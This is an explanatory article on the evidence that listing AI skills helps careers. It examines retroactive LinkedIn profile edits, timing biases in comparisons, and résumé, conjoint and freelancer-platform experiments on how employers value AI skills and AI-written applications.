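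Even if a certificate were accurate, its reward would be hard to measure because people choose whether to get one. In Aka and colleagues' experiment, 21 percent of the applicants who completed the AI interview but failed it reported a new job on LinkedIn five months later, compared with 16 percent of those who never completed it. Failing can't have helped them get hired, so they were probably looking for work harder. The same difference in effort could distort a comparison of members with and without verified skills, and may also distort LinkedIn's 78 percent hiring figure.

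## Allowing for profiles that are edited later

Even an honest skill entry can mislead a researcher, because a profile shows what its owner lists now but not when they began to list it. Job entries do have dates, but people rewrite their titles and descriptions too. In *Time Travel on Professional Profiles*, Bloom, Moore and colleagues (2026) found that between August 2020 and January 2026, 19.7 percent of established American LinkedIn users changed the title or description of at least one job they had already left. Some copies of the abstract give 19.2 percent, which comes from the paper's first version.

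### How the researchers rebuilt old profiles

Two of the four authors work at Revelio Labs, which supplied the data. The company had full copies of profiles from September 2022 and January 2026. Since August 2020 it had also logged the changes its software detected, including the exact characters people altered in job titles and descriptions. The researchers rebuilt an approximate version of each profile for every month from August 2020 to January 2026 by starting from a full copy and undoing logged changes. For March 2021, for example, they could undo every change logged after that month.

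The versions are approximate because the software visits a profile only every so often, with a median gap of 58 days. If it finds the old text on 1 March and the new text on 31 March, the edit could have happened on any day between, so the researchers date it to the midpoint, 16 March. They dropped the 9.7 percent of changes where the visits were more than four months apart, which limits the dating error to about 60 days.

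An edit counted as retroactive only if it came at least 60 days after the person had left the job. A new description of a current job may reflect new duties, but the duties of a finished job can't change. Since the estimated date can be up to 60 days off, a shorter wait could have let in edits that people made during their last weeks in the job.

The sample was 29.4 million US profiles that already existed in September 2022 and had at least 100 connections by the end of the period, a rule meant to limit fake and inactive accounts. The 19.7 percent is therefore not a rate for all LinkedIn members. It is probably too low even for the sample, because the log starts in 2020 and the software misses any edit that someone reverses between two visits. Few of the edits were people tidying up their profiles after leaving a job, since the median edit came more than four years after the job had ended.

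### Who rewrites old jobs

The rates vary widely between groups. The industry figures come from HRD's *Why employers can no longer trust an old LinkedIn job title*, and the rest come from the paper.

| Group | Made at least one retroactive edit |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | 19.7% |
| Under 30 | 38.1% |
| 60 and over | 9.8% |
| MBA holders | 29.3% |
| Associate's degree holders | 16.4% |
| Technology and information | 31.6% |
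| Real estate | 13.9% |
| AI product managers | 70.6% |
| People in AI leadership roles | 56.6% |
| Dental surgeons | 2.4% |

People under 30 edited nearly four times as often as people aged 60 and over, although they have had fewer past jobs to edit. Women (20.2 percent) and men (19.4 percent) edited at almost the same rate. Later edits are therefore more likely to distort comparisons between age groups or industries than comparisons between men and women.

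Seven in ten AI product managers have altered their work histories since 2020, so a study of how people entered that job would rely largely on edited histories if it used today's profiles. Researchers often clean profile data by keeping only profiles with many connections, but this makes the problem worse. Retroactive edits were nearly three times as common on profiles with more than 500 connections as on those with 100 to 200.

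### AI terms in old jobs

Bloom and colleagues counted the retroactive edits that added "AI", "GPT", "LLM" or "artificial intelligence" and subtracted those that removed them. The net rate was fairly flat until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, then rose more than sixfold, and has eased in recent months. The easing could mean workers see less demand for AI skills, or that most people who wanted to add such terms have done so. The researchers estimated the figures for June and July 2024 by drawing a straight line between the neighbouring months, because their software had cut off many descriptions and so recorded false deletions.

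They also measured how much using current profiles distorts estimates for earlier years. To estimate how common AI work was in 2022, they calculated the share of jobs held that year that mention AI, both from the January 2026 copy of the profiles and from the profiles as they stood in 2022. The 2026 copy gives a share about 30 percent higher.

Suppose 10 jobs in 1,000 mentioned AI in 2022 and 30 in 1,000 do in 2026, so the share has tripled. In the 2026 copy, however, 13 of every 1,000 jobs from 2022 mention AI, so the share seems to have grown by a factor of only 2.3. A researcher who relied on that copy would conclude that AI reached workplaces earlier than it did and has spread less since.

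Some of the 30 percent comes from edits to descriptions of jobs that people still hold. A description covers the whole time a person spends in a job. If an accountant has been in the same job since 2019 and adds "AI" in 2024, when her firm adopts it, she will seem to have worked with AI in 2022, two years before she did, even though she hasn't embellished anything.

### An added term can be true

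Gideon Moore, one of the authors, gave an example in Fast Company Middle East's *LinkedIn users are ‘time traveling’ by adding AI keywords to past jobs*. Someone worked on recommendation systems at Amazon from 2013 to 2017 and listed the job as "machine learning engineer". In 2023, when employers were rewarding AI skills, they changed it to "machine learning and AI engineer". The article treats the practice as fundamentally dishonest, but this edit is accurate, since machine learning is a branch of AI. The Next Web's *Workers are rewriting their LinkedIn histories* more reasonably says people may be adding details they had left out, or describing old work in current vocabulary. Comparing two versions of a text can't distinguish these cases from invented experience. Only a test of the skill could expose that.

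Bloom and colleagues interpret the edits as evidence of what workers believe employers want. They argue that the job is over, so only the way workers present it can have changed. Two other sets of terms support this interpretation. Net additions of remote-work terms to old jobs gradually fell, reaching zero by the end of 2025 as employers called staff back to the office. Additions of diversity terms fell sharply in early 2025, after US executive orders against diversity programmes. If people were just remembering more about their old jobs, the additions would be unlikely to follow employers' policies and politics this closely.

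Still, people may change their vocabulary without thinking of employers. An engineer who wrote "machine learning" in 2016 might write "AI" today because everyone else does. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve an old job description may also get an AI term they never asked for. The researchers found that the share of retroactive edits introducing a word typical of chatbot prose, such as "delve" or "showcase", rose from about a third of a percent before ChatGPT to roughly 3 percent by August 2023.

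### When the listing and the new job arrive together

People edit their profiles most when they are changing jobs. The researchers compared 27,140 people who changed employer in January 2023 or later with the same number who stayed, and gave each person who stayed a made-up moving date. A year before the move, 1.1 percent of the movers were making a retroactive edit, already more than twice the rate among people who stayed. The movers' rate began to rise about six months before the move, reached 2.4 percent around the time of the move, and fell back within about three months. Because the dates of edits are estimated, some that seem to follow a move may have come just before it.

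In a related comparison, people were 64 percent more likely to change employer in the period when they edited the entry for an old job than people who made such an edit later. Since both groups edited their profiles at some point, the result can't come only from a lasting difference between people who edit their profiles and people who never do. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that people may edit their profiles because they are already looking for a job, or that the edited profile may help them get one. The study doesn't measure whether the edits help.

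An invented example shows how later edits can affect a career claim. Three analysts have identical profiles in January 2026. Each worked for an insurer from April 2018 to August 2021, then for a retailer, and became an analytics manager at a bank in April 2025. All three profiles include "AI forecasting" in the description of the insurance job.

| Analyst | Added "AI forecasting" | Reason | On the profile in June 2024? |
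|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | June 2019 | She was building the forecasts | Yes |
| Nora | January 2025 | She had started applying for jobs | No |
| Omar | May 2025 | The bank had just trained him in AI | No |

A researcher with only the 2026 copy would conclude that all three had an AI skill by 2021 and rose to management four years later. That order is right only for Ruth. Nora's edit may have helped her get the bank job, or she may just have made it as part of her job search. Omar's edit can't have helped, because he made it a month after he started. In his case, the better job led him to list the skill.

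Across a whole workforce, this timing can create a large gap in job moves between people who list an AI skill and people who don't, even when both groups were equally likely to move. Suppose 100 of 10,000 workers list an AI skill on 1 January, and 10 percent of workers change employer during the year, whether or not they list one. Thirty of the 1,000 movers add an AI skill during the year, and so do 90 of the 9,000 who stay. By 31 December, 220 people list an AI skill, and 40 of them (18.2 percent) have moved. Of the other 9,780 people, 960 (9.8 percent) have moved. People who list an AI skill on 31 December therefore seem 85 percent more likely to have changed employer. If we use the 1 January lists instead, the rate is 10 percent in both groups.

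The example assumes that movers are about three times as likely as others to add the skill. This fits the study, where movers were more than twice as likely to edit their profiles a year before moving and probably over four times as likely around the move, although those rates cover edits of every kind. The 85 percent gap is larger than the 78 percent hiring gap that Rijo reported from LinkedIn. This doesn't prove that LinkedIn's figure comes from timing, but LinkedIn would have to say when it read the skill lists before anyone could treat the figure as a benefit of listing AI.

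### From job descriptions to skill lists

Bloom and colleagues tracked titles and descriptions, not the skills section, so neither the 19.7 percent nor the 30 percent applies directly to skill lists. But those lists change too. The average number of skills people show on online platforms rose from 10 in 2018 to more than 12 in 2023, according to the OECD. The dating problem is probably worse for skill entries, because they aren't tied to a job with a start and an end, as descriptions are.

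Revelio Labs' product guide, *Datasets*, describes a dataset that counts how many of a firm's employees had skills in a given category each month. The dataset links skills to people rather than to jobs. If the skills come from a person's latest profile, the dataset will count someone who adds machine learning in 2025 as having had that skill at a firm she left in 2019.

Since 2023, LinkedIn has let people attach skills to each job they have held. These entries don't reliably show when a person had a skill, because someone can add "machine learning" today to a job they held in 2015. Dorn and colleagues add that the feature may have changed how people report skills in general, which would distort comparisons of the same person before and after 2023.

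Profile edits can distort measures of a person's career as well as their skills. Revelio Labs infers seniority and pay partly from job titles. If someone later changes an old title from "analyst" to "senior analyst", the estimates of their seniority and pay in that job may rise, which would make the move to their next job look like a smaller advance than it was.

Dorn and colleagues looked only at people who had recently changed employer, to get up-to-date profiles. That restriction is sensible in a study of which skills go with which jobs. It can backfire in a study of whether listing a skill leads to a new job, because it would select the very profiles that people had revised around the move.

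### Using the list as it stood before the outcome

The remedy is to use each person's skill list from a date before the outcome, as a sound study of promotions does. A study of moves and promotions in 2025 might use the lists from June 2024. Ruth would go into the AI group, and Nora and Omar into the comparison group, where they would stay whatever they added later. The researcher would also take earlier job titles from the June 2024 copy, and the title of any new job from the first copy that shows it, so that later edits can't change the titles either.

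The researcher has to judge how long a gap to leave between the list and the outcome. If the researcher used the lists from February 2025, Nora would count as having an AI skill and as getting a new job two months later, and the result of her job hunt would look like an effect of the skill. A gap of at least six months should exclude much of the last-minute editing, since edits begin to increase about six months before a move. But it also excludes any quick benefit of listing a skill, which Nora may have had. Even a longer gap won't make the groups alike, because future movers were already editing more than others a year before they moved.

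It helps to report old and new entries separately, because a single figure for all listed skills can hide differences between them. In the study of gaps between jobs, skills that people added during the gap had a substantially stronger link with finding work sooner than skills already on the profile. Recruiters may have responded to the new entries, or the most determined job hunters may have been more likely to add them.

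People also add new jobs to their profiles late. Someone who opens their profile to add a skill may at the same time enter a job they started months ago. Athey and Palikot (2024) checked for this problem in *The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market*, an experiment that prompted randomly chosen learners to add a course certificate to LinkedIn and then looked for new jobs on their profiles. The results held when they left out jobs that began in the first four months after the random assignment. Studies without an experiment can make the same check by leaving out jobs that began soon after a person's skill list changed.

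All this requires old copies of profiles, such as the monthly versions that Bloom and colleagues rebuilt. Very old copies, such as the 2019 profiles in Dorn and colleagues' study, predate ChatGPT, so nobody could have written them with it in mind. For the same reason, they contain almost no user-level AI skills, so a study of those skills has to start from lists made in 2023 or later. Even a well-dated list shows only whether the listing came before a career advance, not whether the skill caused it, because ambitious people may list AI early and advance later for other reasons. A researcher who has only today's profiles can still use them as the starting lists and wait a year or two for the outcomes.

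## Testing by experiment what listing an AI skill does

In an experiment the researcher decides who lists the skill, so ambition and job hunting can't affect it. A typical researcher writes one résumé, makes a copy with a few lines about AI added, and tosses a coin for each vacancy to choose which version to send. Both versions give the same age, degree and years with each employer, so none of these can explain a difference in replies. The coin toss also spreads generous and picky employers evenly between the versions, apart from luck. If 500 employers get each version, and 75 reply positively to the AI version and 60 to the plain one, the callback rates are 15 and 12 percent, and the estimated effect of the AI lines is 3 percentage points.

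The experiment measures the effect of listing the skill, not of having it. The invented applicant has no skills, so any difference in callbacks comes from what employers believe when they read the résumé. Someone who listed the skill falsely would get the same extra callbacks as someone who listed it honestly, and about a fifth of Aka and colleagues' applicants falsely listed at least one programming skill. The experiment also can't show whether the skill would make anyone better at the job.

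Researchers run such experiments in two ways. In a correspondence study, they send applications to real vacancies and count callbacks. The employers don't know about the study, but each application gets at most one reply. In a conjoint experiment, people with hiring experience choose between invented candidates on a screen. Researchers can collect thousands of choices in a few weeks and vary many details at once, but the choices don't lead to interviews.

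### Real applications in Britain

Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025), in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, sent 1,185 applications for entry-level jobs in the UK in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. They added advanced AI qualifications, which the advertisements had not asked for, to a random selection of the résumés. They found no statistically significant difference in callbacks, whether they counted only invitations to interview or any positive reply.

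"No significant difference" can mean that the qualifications did nothing, or that the study was too small to show what they did. A rough formula gives the smallest difference a study of this kind can reliably detect:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the callback rate and n is the number of applications of each version. The factor of 2.8 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Danilov, Firpo and Niemann (2021) expected a callback rate of 17 percent in their preregistered plan, *Impact of AI Skills on Callback in Job Applications*. At that rate, a study with 1,185 applications in total could reliably detect a difference of about 6 points. AI qualifications that raised callbacks from 17 to 20 percent would be valuable to a job hunter, but this study would probably have missed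 the effect.

The researchers also looked at six types of job separately. Employers in marketing and engineering replied more often to the AI résumés, but the researchers found no significant effect in finance, human resources, IT or logistics.

| Job type | Interview invitations, with and without AI | Any positive reply, with and without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 16% and 7% (p = 0.075) | 24% and 12% (p = 0.043) |
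| Engineering | 10% and 4% (p = 0.163) | 20% and 8% (p = 0.024) |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the AI qualifications made no difference. A blog post by an economist, *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026), warns against reading much into these results, because a researcher who makes many comparisons will find some significant ones by luck. If the qualifications were useless, at least one of the six job types would still pass the 5 percent threshold about 26 percent of the time. The standard correction for six comparisons requires a p-value below 0.008, and none of the four p-values in the table is close to that.

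Luck is not a complete explanation, though, because two of six types would pass the threshold on the same measure by luck alone only about 3 percent of the time. The marketing result is more credible than the engineering result because marketing was one of the three job types in the registered plan and engineering was not. A real effect in these two types would also be consistent with the overall result, since a gain of 12 points in two of six types and none in the other four averages 4 points, which is less than the study could reliably detect.

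Firpo and colleagues also surveyed more than 700 people with hiring experience to check whether employers might have overlooked the qualifications. The respondents did notice them, and took them as a sign of stronger technical skills but weaker social skills, so listing them may have both helped and harmed an applicant. The conference abstract *Do AI skills improve employment chances?* (Danilov, Firpo and Niemann, 2025) adds that employers valued AI skills more in vacancies that asked for a narrow set of skills. That finding comes from yet another division of the same 1,185 applications, so it needs to be tested on new data.

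Drydakis (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects*, found a very large effect using real applicants. He recruited four economics students from one English university, all aged 21 and with the same class of degree. One man and one woman had taken a module on AI in business, and the other two had taken a general business module that also taught data analysis. From August to December 2022, his team applied on their behalf for entry-level business jobs at 1,338 firms. Each firm received applications from two students of the same sex, only one of whom had taken the AI module.

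| Pair | Firms | Invited both | Invited only the AI student | Invited only the classmate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 680 | 181 | 188 | 8 |
| Women | 658 | 190 | 141 | 22 |

The AI students got interview invitations from 52 percent of the firms, compared with 30 percent for their classmates. Most of the gain came from firms with more than 250 employees, where the AI module added about 42 percentage points, compared with about 6 at smaller firms.

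Drydakis also reports higher pay, based on the pay advertised by firms that offered interviews rather than on actual salaries. With occupation and firm size held constant, advertised pay was 10.5 log points, or about 11 percent, higher for the AI students' invitations than for their classmates'. Each pair had applied for the same jobs, so the gap arose because better-paying employers were more likely to invite only the AI student. Anglia Ruskin University's *AI knowledge gets your foot in the door* gives the raw gap for women, which is 13 percent.

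The main weakness is the small number of applicants. Drydakis matched the students closely but did not assign the AI module at random, and only two of them had taken it. If the man who had taken it also had a more appealing name or a better-written cover letter than the man he was paired with, all 680 firms saw that advantage along with the AI paragraph. Sending more applications would not remove it. Drydakis varied the layout of the applications and the order in which his team sent them. But to separate the effect of the AI paragraph from that of the student, he would have had to swap the paragraph between the two students, which real applicants can't honestly do.

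He tried to rule out such differences by asking 85 managers to rate the applications, and they gave both sets almost the same marks for overall quality, analytical skills and knowledge of business. This suggests that the wording didn't favour either set, but it makes it surprising that real employers invited one set of applicants nearly twice as often as the other.

A much larger randomised study is feasible. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) sent four randomly generated résumés to each of 9,220 US job advertisements, or 36,880 in all. A study of that size with an AI skill listed on half of the résumés could detect an effect of roughly one percentage point at a callback rate of 17 percent.

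### Choices between invented candidates

Stephany and colleagues ran the largest experiment on AI skills in hiring in August and September 2025. They showed 1,725 people with hiring experience pairs of invented résumés for a job as an office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer. Each person chose which of two candidates to invite 10 to 15 times, giving 22,195 comparisons in total. According to the abstract, the recruiters came from the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany. The data section counts 921 from the United Kingdom and 729 from the United States, leaving 75 of the 1,725 unaccounted for. Stephany's summary for the World Economic Forum names only the United Kingdom and the United States, so the results are best read as evidence about those two countries.

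In the simplest pairs, two candidates of the same sex, age and education differed mainly in that only one listed AI skills. Recruiters chose candidates with an AI certificate from a university or technology company 61 to 62 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if AI skills made no difference. They chose candidates who only declared the skill themselves slightly less often than those with certificates. Across jobs and types of evidence, AI skills raised the chance of being chosen by about 8 to 15 percentage points.

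Software engineers gained most. Recruiters chose them about 60 percent of the time when they declared AI skills themselves and about 71 percent when they had a LinkedIn certificate. Self-declared AI skills hardly helped graphic designers. Among recruiters who mentioned AI when explaining their choices, 44 percent of those recruiting for design jobs were negative about it, compared with 25 percent for office assistants and 22 percent for software engineers.

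Recruiters' choices also varied with their own use of generative AI. Those who used it daily or weekly chose software engineers with AI skills nearly 75 percent of the time. Those who used it monthly or less chose candidates with AI skills only about 50 to 55 percent of the time, whatever the job. Stephany and colleagues didn't assign recruiters to use AI, so this comparison can't establish that using it caused the difference. Recruiters who use AI heavily may also work for firms that need it.

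Other pairs put one candidate at a disadvantage, by setting a candidate of about 60 against one of about 32, or a less educated candidate against a graduate. Without AI skills, the older candidates won 30 to 38 percent of the time, depending on the job. With an AI certificate, older software engineers and office assistants won close to half the time. Stephany and colleagues conclude that AI skills can offset the penalty for age. But the younger candidate in these pairs never listed AI skills, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when both have them.

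They also conclude that formal certificates, which otherwise add little, play a significant additional role for office assistants without a degree. Their regression results support this exception only weakly. The results are in odds, meaning the chance of an invitation divided by the chance of no invitation. The last column applies them to a candidate who would win an invitation 40 percent of the time without AI skills.

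| AI skills shown by an office assistant without a degree | Odds multiplied by | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 40% |
| Self-declared | 2.5 | 63% |
| LinkedIn certificate | 1.8 | 55% |
| Technology company's certificate | 1.9 | 56% |
| University certificate | 2.8 | 65% |

The university certificate beat self-declaration by two points, which is well within the margin of error, and the other two certificates did worse than self-declaration. A LinkedIn certificate also did worse than self-declaration in all five of the other regressions for older or less educated candidates. The most likely reason is that the researchers gave the self-declared résumés both an AI entry in the skills section and supporting text in the job descriptions, such as a claim to have automated workflows with named tools. Recruiters may reasonably have preferred an account of using AI at work to proof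 of having finished a course.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Date | Applicants | What each employer or recruiter compared | Effect of AI skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firpo and colleagues | 2021 | Invented, entry-level | One application against the ordinary competition | None detected |
| Drydakis | August to December 2022 | Four real graduates | Two classmates, along with the ordinary competition | 22 points more invitations |
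| Stephany and colleagues | August to September 2025 | Invented, in three jobs | Two similar résumés, one of which had to win | 8 to 15 points |

The last two effects are on different scales, because Drydakis's employers could invite both students or neither, while Stephany and colleagues' recruiters had to choose one. If every firm that treated Drydakis's two students alike had instead chosen one by coin toss, the AI student in the male pair would have been chosen by the 188 firms that invited only him and by half of the 484 that treated the men alike, or 63 percent of all 680. The AI student in the female pair would have been chosen by 59 percent. Both figures fall within the range of 58 to 65 percent that Stephany and colleagues' estimate implies, so the two studies agree quite well.

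The conversion also shows why a forced choice can exaggerate the benefit of listing an AI skill. A recruiter with five interview slots might slightly prefer the candidate with AI skills and still invite both, but a forced choice counts that slight preference as much as a firm rejection of the other candidate. If every recruiter felt this way, the candidate with AI skills would win every comparison, yet listing the skill would bring no extra interviews. Stephany and colleagues acknowledge that their results are stated preferences in a hypothetical setting. The Microsoft AI Economy Institute funded the work, and Microsoft gains if people see AI skills as valuable.

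Firpo and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with the others, because their study would almost certainly have detected a 22-point effect. The study's date may well explain the difference from Stephany and colleagues' result, since few employers of office staff were thinking about AI in 2021 and most were by 2025. It doesn't explain the difference from Drydakis's result, because his team had already been applying for jobs for about four months when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022.

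The type of applicant may matter more. Drydakis's graduates had all done well in mathematics and statistics, and employers may value an AI module more when it comes on top of that training. Nearly all of the effect arose at large firms, which made up much of his sample. However, his jobs included finance and marketing posts much like those studied by Firpo and colleagues, who found no effect in finance.

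The difference in the table's second-to-last column seems at least as important. In both studies that found a clear benefit, employers could compare two nearly identical applicants, one with AI skills and one without. When everything else is equal, almost any extra qualification can break the tie. Firpo and colleagues planned to send no more than one application to each company, so the AI qualifications had to make up for whatever advantages the other applicants had. That is closer to the situation of an ordinary job hunter, who rarely competes with a classmate of the same age with the same degree. An ordinary job hunter probably gains less than 8 to 15 points from adding AI to a résumé. An application experiment run today could check this, and the blog post on Firpo and colleagues' study ends with a wish for one.

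### When everyone can send a good application

All three studies measure the effect of listing AI skills when the rival applicant, or most rivals, don't list them. The benefit may shrink as more people do. For example, an employer might interview five of 50 applicants, and those who list AI skills might be one and a half times as likely to get an interview as those who don't. If five applicants list them, each has a 14 percent chance and the others have 9.5 percent. If all 50 list them, everyone has a 10 percent chance. The employer still holds five interviews, so the early listers gained at the expense of other applicants. The experiments therefore can't show that teaching AI skills to everyone would lead to more interviews overall.

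AI can speed this up by making impressive applications easy to write. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a case on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where people bid for short remote jobs with a price and a cover letter. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that wrote a letter for a particular job with one click. The researchers had data on 5.8 million bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs, and unlike employers, they could see which letters had been started with the tool.

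They measured how closely each letter matched the job post by comparing the words in the two texts, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. A letter that mentions the WordPress plugin named in the post scores higher than one that promises hard work. Before the tool came out, a score higher by a fairly typical amount (one standard deviation) went with a 17 percent higher chance of winning the job. A well-matched letter was a useful signal because it showed that the applicant had read the post and understood the work.

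People with access to the tool sent better-matched letters. Their chance of a callback also rose by about 0.4 percentage points from 7.4 percent, a relative gain of 5.2 percent. Cui and colleagues call this gain suggestive rather than robust. The estimate relies on the assumption that callbacks for people with and without access would otherwise have changed at the same rate, and a small departure from that assumption would eliminate the gain.

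The change in how employers used the letters is much clearer, and it happened within a month. After the tool arrived, the link between a well-matched letter and a callback weakened by 52 percent, and the link with winning the job disappeared. The link with callbacks weakened by 70 percent for letters written with the tool and by 36 percent for letters written without it, so people who still wrote their own letters also got less credit for them. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation on the site grew 22 percent stronger, which favours established workers over newcomers, who have no reputation yet. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted the letters most.

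These last results compare the months before and after the launch, so other events could have contributed, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-4 a month earlier. But more capable general chatbots would weaken cover letters for the same reason.

A randomised experiment by Cowgill and colleagues (2026), *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, confirms part of the explanation. Job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and employers and investors judged how expert each writer was. The researchers knew the writers' real experience, so they could measure the evaluators' errors. ChatGPT improved the pitches but made them more alike, and evaluators' errors rose by 4 to 9 percent. Evaluators' demand for other evidence, such as background checks, rose by 6 to 9 percent, although such evidence costs more than reading a text.

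Cowgill and colleagues show that AI hides expertise when it helps novices more, but makes expertise easier to see when it helps experts more. Suppose an expert's pitch scores 80 without AI and a novice's scores 60. If AI adds 5 points to the expert's score and 15 to the novice's, the gap falls from 20 points to 10, and the two become harder to tell apart. If it adds 20 to the expert's and 5 to the novice's, the gap grows to 35. Something like the second case happened among writers from non-English-speaking countries. ChatGPT helped the experts in that group significantly more than the others, and evaluators judged those writers more accurately.

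Typing "AI" into a skill list never took much effort, so chatbots can hardly make it easier. But writing a convincing account of building an application around a language model used to require some knowledge of how to do it. Stephany and colleagues had Google's Gemini write the content of the résumés in their experiment, so the recruiters were rewarding AI experience that a chatbot had made up. Polished claims therefore still worked in the autumn of 2025. If recruiters come to discount such claims as quickly as employers on Freelancer.com discounted cover letters, the advantage of 8 to 15 points won't last.

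In theory, certificates and work histories should be more reliable evidence of skill, because a chatbot can't produce them on request. The evidence is mixed. Employers on Freelancer.com turned to work histories, but Stephany and colleagues' recruiters gave little extra credit for certificates. UX Tigers, a website about user-experience design, reports a UCLA study of 2.26 million freelance contracts in which clients gave less attention to skills and credentials in occupations more exposed to AI. Perhaps those clients believe that AI has narrowed the differences between workers, in which case better proof of skill wouldn't help much.

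### From an interview to a career

None of the three résumé studies measures whether listing AI skills leads to a job or a promotion. Two used fictitious applicants, and in the third, Drydakis's students could attend the interviews but he counted only invitations. Interviewers can ask about the skill, so an applicant who has it could gain more from listing it than the callback figures suggest, while one who doesn't could gain nothing. The figures are even less informative about promotion, because managers usually already know the person's work.

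Experiments can follow careers if they randomise something that happens to real people. Athey and Palikot came fairly close to this by prompting randomly chosen learners to show a certificate on LinkedIn. Every learner had earned a certificate, so the groups were equally skilled on average, and the outcome was a new job rather than an employer's reply. Like the résumé experiments, their experiment measures the effect of showing a skill, but among people who had really taken the course.

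To measure the effect of having a skill, researchers have to randomly assign who learns it. Fairlie and Bahr did something similar when they randomised who received free computers, and they found no detectable gain in pay. Their experiment was not specifically about AI skills.

A training experiment that tracked promotions would have to be very large. If 10 percent of workers are promoted in a year and an AI course raised that to 11 percent, the relative gain would be 10 percent, close to the 11 percent that LinkedIn reports. To detect it, the experiment would need about 14,000 people in each group, by the formula above. That is nearly 100 times as many people in total as in the computer experiment.
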